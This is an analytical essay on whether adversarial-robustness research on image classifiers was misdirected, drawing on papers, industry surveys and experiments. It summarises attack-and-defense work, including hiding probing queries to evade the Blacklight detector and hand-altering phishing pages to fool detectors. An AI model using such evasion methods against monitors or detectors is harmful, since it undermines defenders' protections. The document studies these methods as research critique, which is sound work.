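Research on norm-bounded robustness led to real discoveries, but the field may still have wasted much of its effort or misdescribed its purpose. Carlini counted over nine thousand papers on adversarial examples by 2024. Critics complain that many of the researchers promised security and claimed a scientific purpose only when challenged. They also argue that the work drew effort away from realistic attacks and other kinds of failure, and that researchers could have learned the same things in other ways.

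### Promises of security

When Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2018, they cited about seventy works that treat resistance to restricted perturbations as a security improvement, and nine follow-up papers on adversarial examples that had some other motive. They didn't search systematically, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Some of the security claims were strong. Cihang Xie and colleagues, for example, wrote that such perturbations "pose a great security danger to the deployment of commercial machine learning systems".

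The closest thing to a proper count is in *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), for which Albert, Delano and colleagues read the 91 papers on attacks and defenses at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference had asked for a statement of each paper's broader impact, and 88 papers included one. In 62 statements, the writers treated robustness as a goal in itself, often because they thought AI needed it before people could use it in risky settings. In 11 they didn't, and 15 were unclear. Only 36 of the 88 statements named a specific use for the work, most often self-driving cars or health care.

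The papers' societal impact statements mention applications, which is awkward for the basic-science argument, since it values robustness research for what it reveals about learning. But the statements are imperfect evidence of why researchers did the work. The conference asked about consequences for society, so even someone who cared only about generalization had a reason to mention applications. Albert and colleagues found that 58 of the 88 statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Some of the papers also dealt with other attacks, such as poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

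Defenders can reply that the scientific motive came first and was not invented in 2018 to escape criticism. In his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini describes the early papers on adversarial examples in neural networks as "entirely focused on generalization", and says that a parallel line of work considered security. The early papers support him. Szegedy and colleagues were investigating a puzzle about networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ limit by the precision of image data.

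This reply clears the founders, but it does less for someone who promised safer cars in 2018. Olsson thought that experts usually know the difference between a research problem and a threat model, but many of them blurred it in print. The difference affects how a paper should be judged. Work on security should face realistic attackers, and work on learning should explain something. A paper that claims the first purpose and retreats to the second may do neither. Gilmer and colleagues note that the papers without a security motive did not evaluate their methods by robustness scores. (One of the nine was the paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which they credit with establishing the norm-ball error rate as a metric.)

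A researcher's motives can also be mixed, or change. Two years after his warning about commercial systems, Xie led the work on AdvProp, which used attacked pictures to improve accuracy on ordinary ones. That result is useful whatever his original motive. The harm came from misleading claims to engineers and funders that the work would protect systems, when nobody had checked whether it would.

### Blurred logos

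*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares the research with practice at companies. Several of the researchers worked in industry, including one at Meta. In the typical research scenario they describe, a spammer sends posts to one classifier, sees whether it blocks them, and adjusts.

At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defense. The first looks for automated behavior, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for activity unlike that of normal users. Only the last examines the post's content, using the kind of network that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer stopped him, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

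Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's detector, built from several image classifiers, had flagged 9,174 pages for human review because it was too uncertain about them. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping images (20) and leaving out the company's name (16). The researchers concluded that these methods probably didn't come from gradient calculations, though they couldn't be certain.

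The analysts only received pages that the detector was uncertain about. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, the analysts would not have seen it. The study shows that crude attacks are common and sometimes work, which is enough to explain why an attacker might not bother with anything better, but it is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated attacks.

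### What companies worry about

The people who run these systems have mostly had other priorities. In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organizations, most of them in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, which attack on machine learning would hurt them most.

| Attack | Organizations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
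| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| Planting a backdoor | 4 |
| Finding out whether someone's data was used in training | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples made from physical objects | 0 |

The published counts add up to 29, although each organization was supposed to choose one. Only six organizations were ready to assign staff to the security of their machine learning. One analyst said their main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

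Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Some reported that attackers had evaded their models or poisoned their data, but respondents seemed to worry more about ordinary security problems, such as access control and stolen computing resources. When they called an attack irrelevant, it was often because of how their organization used the model. For example, a model that outsiders can't reach is hard to probe.

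These survey results may reflect practitioners' knowledge as much as the risk. Grosse and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them, but only 28.7% of the sample claimed such knowledge. In the earlier interviews, 5 of the 28 organizations claimed it. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that physical adversarial examples ranked low because none of the organizations made anything like cars or drones. Both studies predate the widespread use of chatbots. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), an interview study, still starts from such findings, including one that practitioners neglect security because they put functionality first.

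Practitioners' lack of interest undercuts the claim that norm-bounded defenses met a need in industry, though it doesn't prove that adversarial examples are harmless. Companies wanted help with almost every kind of security, and 22 of the 25 that gave Kumar and colleagues a clear answer said they lacked the right tools. The defense that researchers had refined most was against an attack that few of these companies ranked first.

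### Defending a model that stands alone

Security researchers also concentrated on images. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used image data, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are known to be active. Only 20% experimented on real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper is correct taken individually, but they object to the blind spots left when so many papers make the same choice.

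Carlini made a similar complaint in his 2021 talk. He scored attacks on whether they had new ideas, targeted a real system, and used a realistic threat model. He also divided research into identifying new problems and solving known ones, and argued that real systems are better for exposing the limits of current tools. He thought people should learn something new from a defense, and by that standard another small gain in robust accuracy is worth little without a new idea.

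*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) gives some support for this, with findings that experiments on single photographs could not have revealed. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program code that combined the answers of several models, and making each model more accurate didn't fix them. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every detail of the system. Physical adversarial objects worked unreliably on video, fooling the network in some frames but not in others.

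They conclude that defenses for individual models have not substantially improved security in practice, but that the repeated cycles of attack and defense produced valuable insights for machine-learning research. This is close to the basic-science argument, though their main concern was security.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the standard rules held back practical defenses. The rules let an attacker know everything and query the model without limit, while a defender may only change the model. All 31 defenses against adversarial examples in a widely used IBM software library either filter inputs or retrain the model. Reviewers demand near-perfect defenses but accept attacks with generous assumptions. One attack they criticize was meant to let hospital staff read patients' records without setting off an alarm. In one version, the attacker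 needed to know about 30% of the week's record accesses, or nearly 25,000, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would observe about 140 accesses.

In one experiment, researchers added a detector called Blacklight to CIFAR-10 networks to show what the standard rules leave out. Blacklight raises an alarm when a new picture closely resembles one of the last 50, which exposes attackers who repeatedly send slightly altered copies of the same picture. Without the detector, all 100 attacks eventually succeeded. The table shows how many succeeded before it raised an alarm.

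| Network | Gradient attack | Square Attack (no gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Adversarially trained | 7 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

An attacker can try to evade the detector by hiding the attack among unrelated pictures. Putting 35 unrelated rounds between attempts raised the gradient attack's success rate against the adversarially trained network from 7% to 25%, and Eykholt and colleagues report a rate of almost 100% with longer gaps. They argue that hiding takes time and money, and that the attacker has to guess how long the detector's memory is.

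A bigger weakness is that the gradient attack assumes full knowledge of the network. Someone with a copy could prepare the attack on it and send only the finished picture, so the detector would have nothing to compare it with. Attackers without a copy can try attacks that transfer from their own networks. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary to stop an input prepared in advance. Their experiment therefore shows that probing is easy to notice, but it doesn't establish that watching for probing makes a system safe.

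Adversarial training also helped in the experiment. With no detector, it raised the number of rounds the gradient attack needed from two to about seven, which gives a detector more chances to catch the attack. A defense that looks mediocre when the model is tested alone can therefore be useful as part of a system. Researchers who reported only robust accuracy could not see this benefit.

None of this shows what the same researchers would have studied without the norm ball. Some would have left for other topics, and others did study different failures. Gilmer, for example, worked on concentric spheres, noise and image frequencies. But the evidence from the security conferences is hard to dismiss, because researchers there had strong reasons to choose realistic targets and most still chose images.

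### A cat with an elephant's skin

The third complaint is that researchers could have learned how networks fail without attacking them. The best-known example is the discovery of texture bias, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape and answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture and answered "elephant". A network trained on pictures with randomly replaced textures relied more on shape and was more accurate on many kinds of distorted images.

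The experiment required neither an attacker nor a norm ball. Its result was easier to understand than most work on perturbations, since anyone can understand what it means to identify an animal by its skin. It also suggested a remedy, though Salman and colleagues later found that networks trained this way transferred worse to new tasks than adversarially trained ones.

In 2020, Geirhos and another group of colleagues described texture bias as one case of what they called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test pictures but fails under harder conditions. For example, a network may recognize cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. The group argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning, and recommended testing networks on data that differs from the training set.

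The shortcut account overlaps heavily with Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, but the two approaches find different things. Grass covers much of the picture, so a small L∞ perturbation can't remove it, and a norm-bounded attack may never reveal that the network depends on it. Santurkar and colleagues' horse classifier relied on blue sky, a shortcut of this kind, even after adversarial training.

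A norm-bounded attack can find patterns that nobody would think to test, because it follows the gradient to whatever the network responds to. To make the cat with elephant skin, by contrast, the researchers had to suspect beforehand that texture mattered. However, the perturbations an attack finds often look like noise, and researchers may need years to work out what they mean.

Random changes are a poor substitute for worst-case search, as the noise experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed. Gilmer and colleagues favored tests with random transformations, but they acknowledged that training on random perturbations has less effect than training on worst-case ones. The findings can be divided by whether they needed worst-case search.

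| Finding | What researchers used | Was worst-case search necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks prefer texture to shape | Pictures with swapped textures | No |
| Networks can classify pictures from fine detail that people overlook | An image filter | No |
| A network can learn real classes from wrong labels | Another network's mistakes | No |
| A change too small to alter what people see can carry such information | Attacks in the norm ball | Yes |
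| Very rare errors can lie close to almost every input | A search along the surface of a sphere | Yes, but not a norm ball |
| Adversarial training overfits when ordinary training does not | Attacks on every batch of training pictures | Yes |
| Small, well-chosen changes can switch what people see | Perturbations designed with robust networks | Yes |

Researchers could have learned without attacks that networks succeed by using patterns people don't expect. They needed attacks to discover how small a change to an input can alter a network's output, and what happens when networks are trained to resist such changes. This contribution is narrower than defenders of the research sometimes claim, but texture experiments could not have supplied it. The experiment with concentric spheres also shows that the search for adversarial examples doesn't have to take place in a norm ball.

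### One short equation

*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a blog post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests that so many people worked on this problem, even if better ones were available, because it was easy and fun. The post points out that the problem fits in "one short equation" and needs no knowledge of any particular field. The results are also funny, since a network that has learned to recognize a thousand kinds of object can mistake a cat for guacamole, and they make people look good by comparison. The post offers this explanation as speculation, and there is no survey of researchers to confirm it.

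Being easy to work on is an advantage in a research problem. A student with a rented computer could download CIFAR-10, run a published attack and compare the result with everyone else's. Gilmer and colleagues saw the number of papers as evidence that clear rules encourage further work, and Evtimov and colleagues credit shared tasks and benchmarks with some of the most important advances in machine learning. Convenience is an accepted reason for choosing a research subject in genetics too, where the fruit fly was chosen partly because it is cheap and breeds quickly.

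Entrants in a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe faced a more realistic problem. They had to alter ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector on every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors by querying them many times. They switched to changing the pages by hand, which required expert knowledge of HTML, the code behind web pages. They needed 320 queries and finished on the last of 42 days. A lone contestant needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners' attack was better by the usual academic measure, the number of queries, although it took far more work.

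Robustness problems without a precise mathematical definition are slow to study, and results are hard to compare across papers. A young researcher who needs publications therefore has good reasons to choose the norm-bounded problem instead. Those reasons are unrelated to how much the problem can teach, so the size of its literature is poor evidence of its importance. The same incentives favor small variations on an existing defense, which are easier to produce than an explanation.

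Working without domain knowledge is also risky because nothing in the domain can correct a mistake. Someone who alters malware quickly finds out if the program stops running, and a phisher finds out if victims no longer recognize the bank's page. In the norm ball, the problem's definition assumes that every altered picture keeps its label, and a computer can score millions of them without anyone looking. Four years passed between the paper that introduced the L∞ version and Sharif and colleagues' test of that assumption on people.
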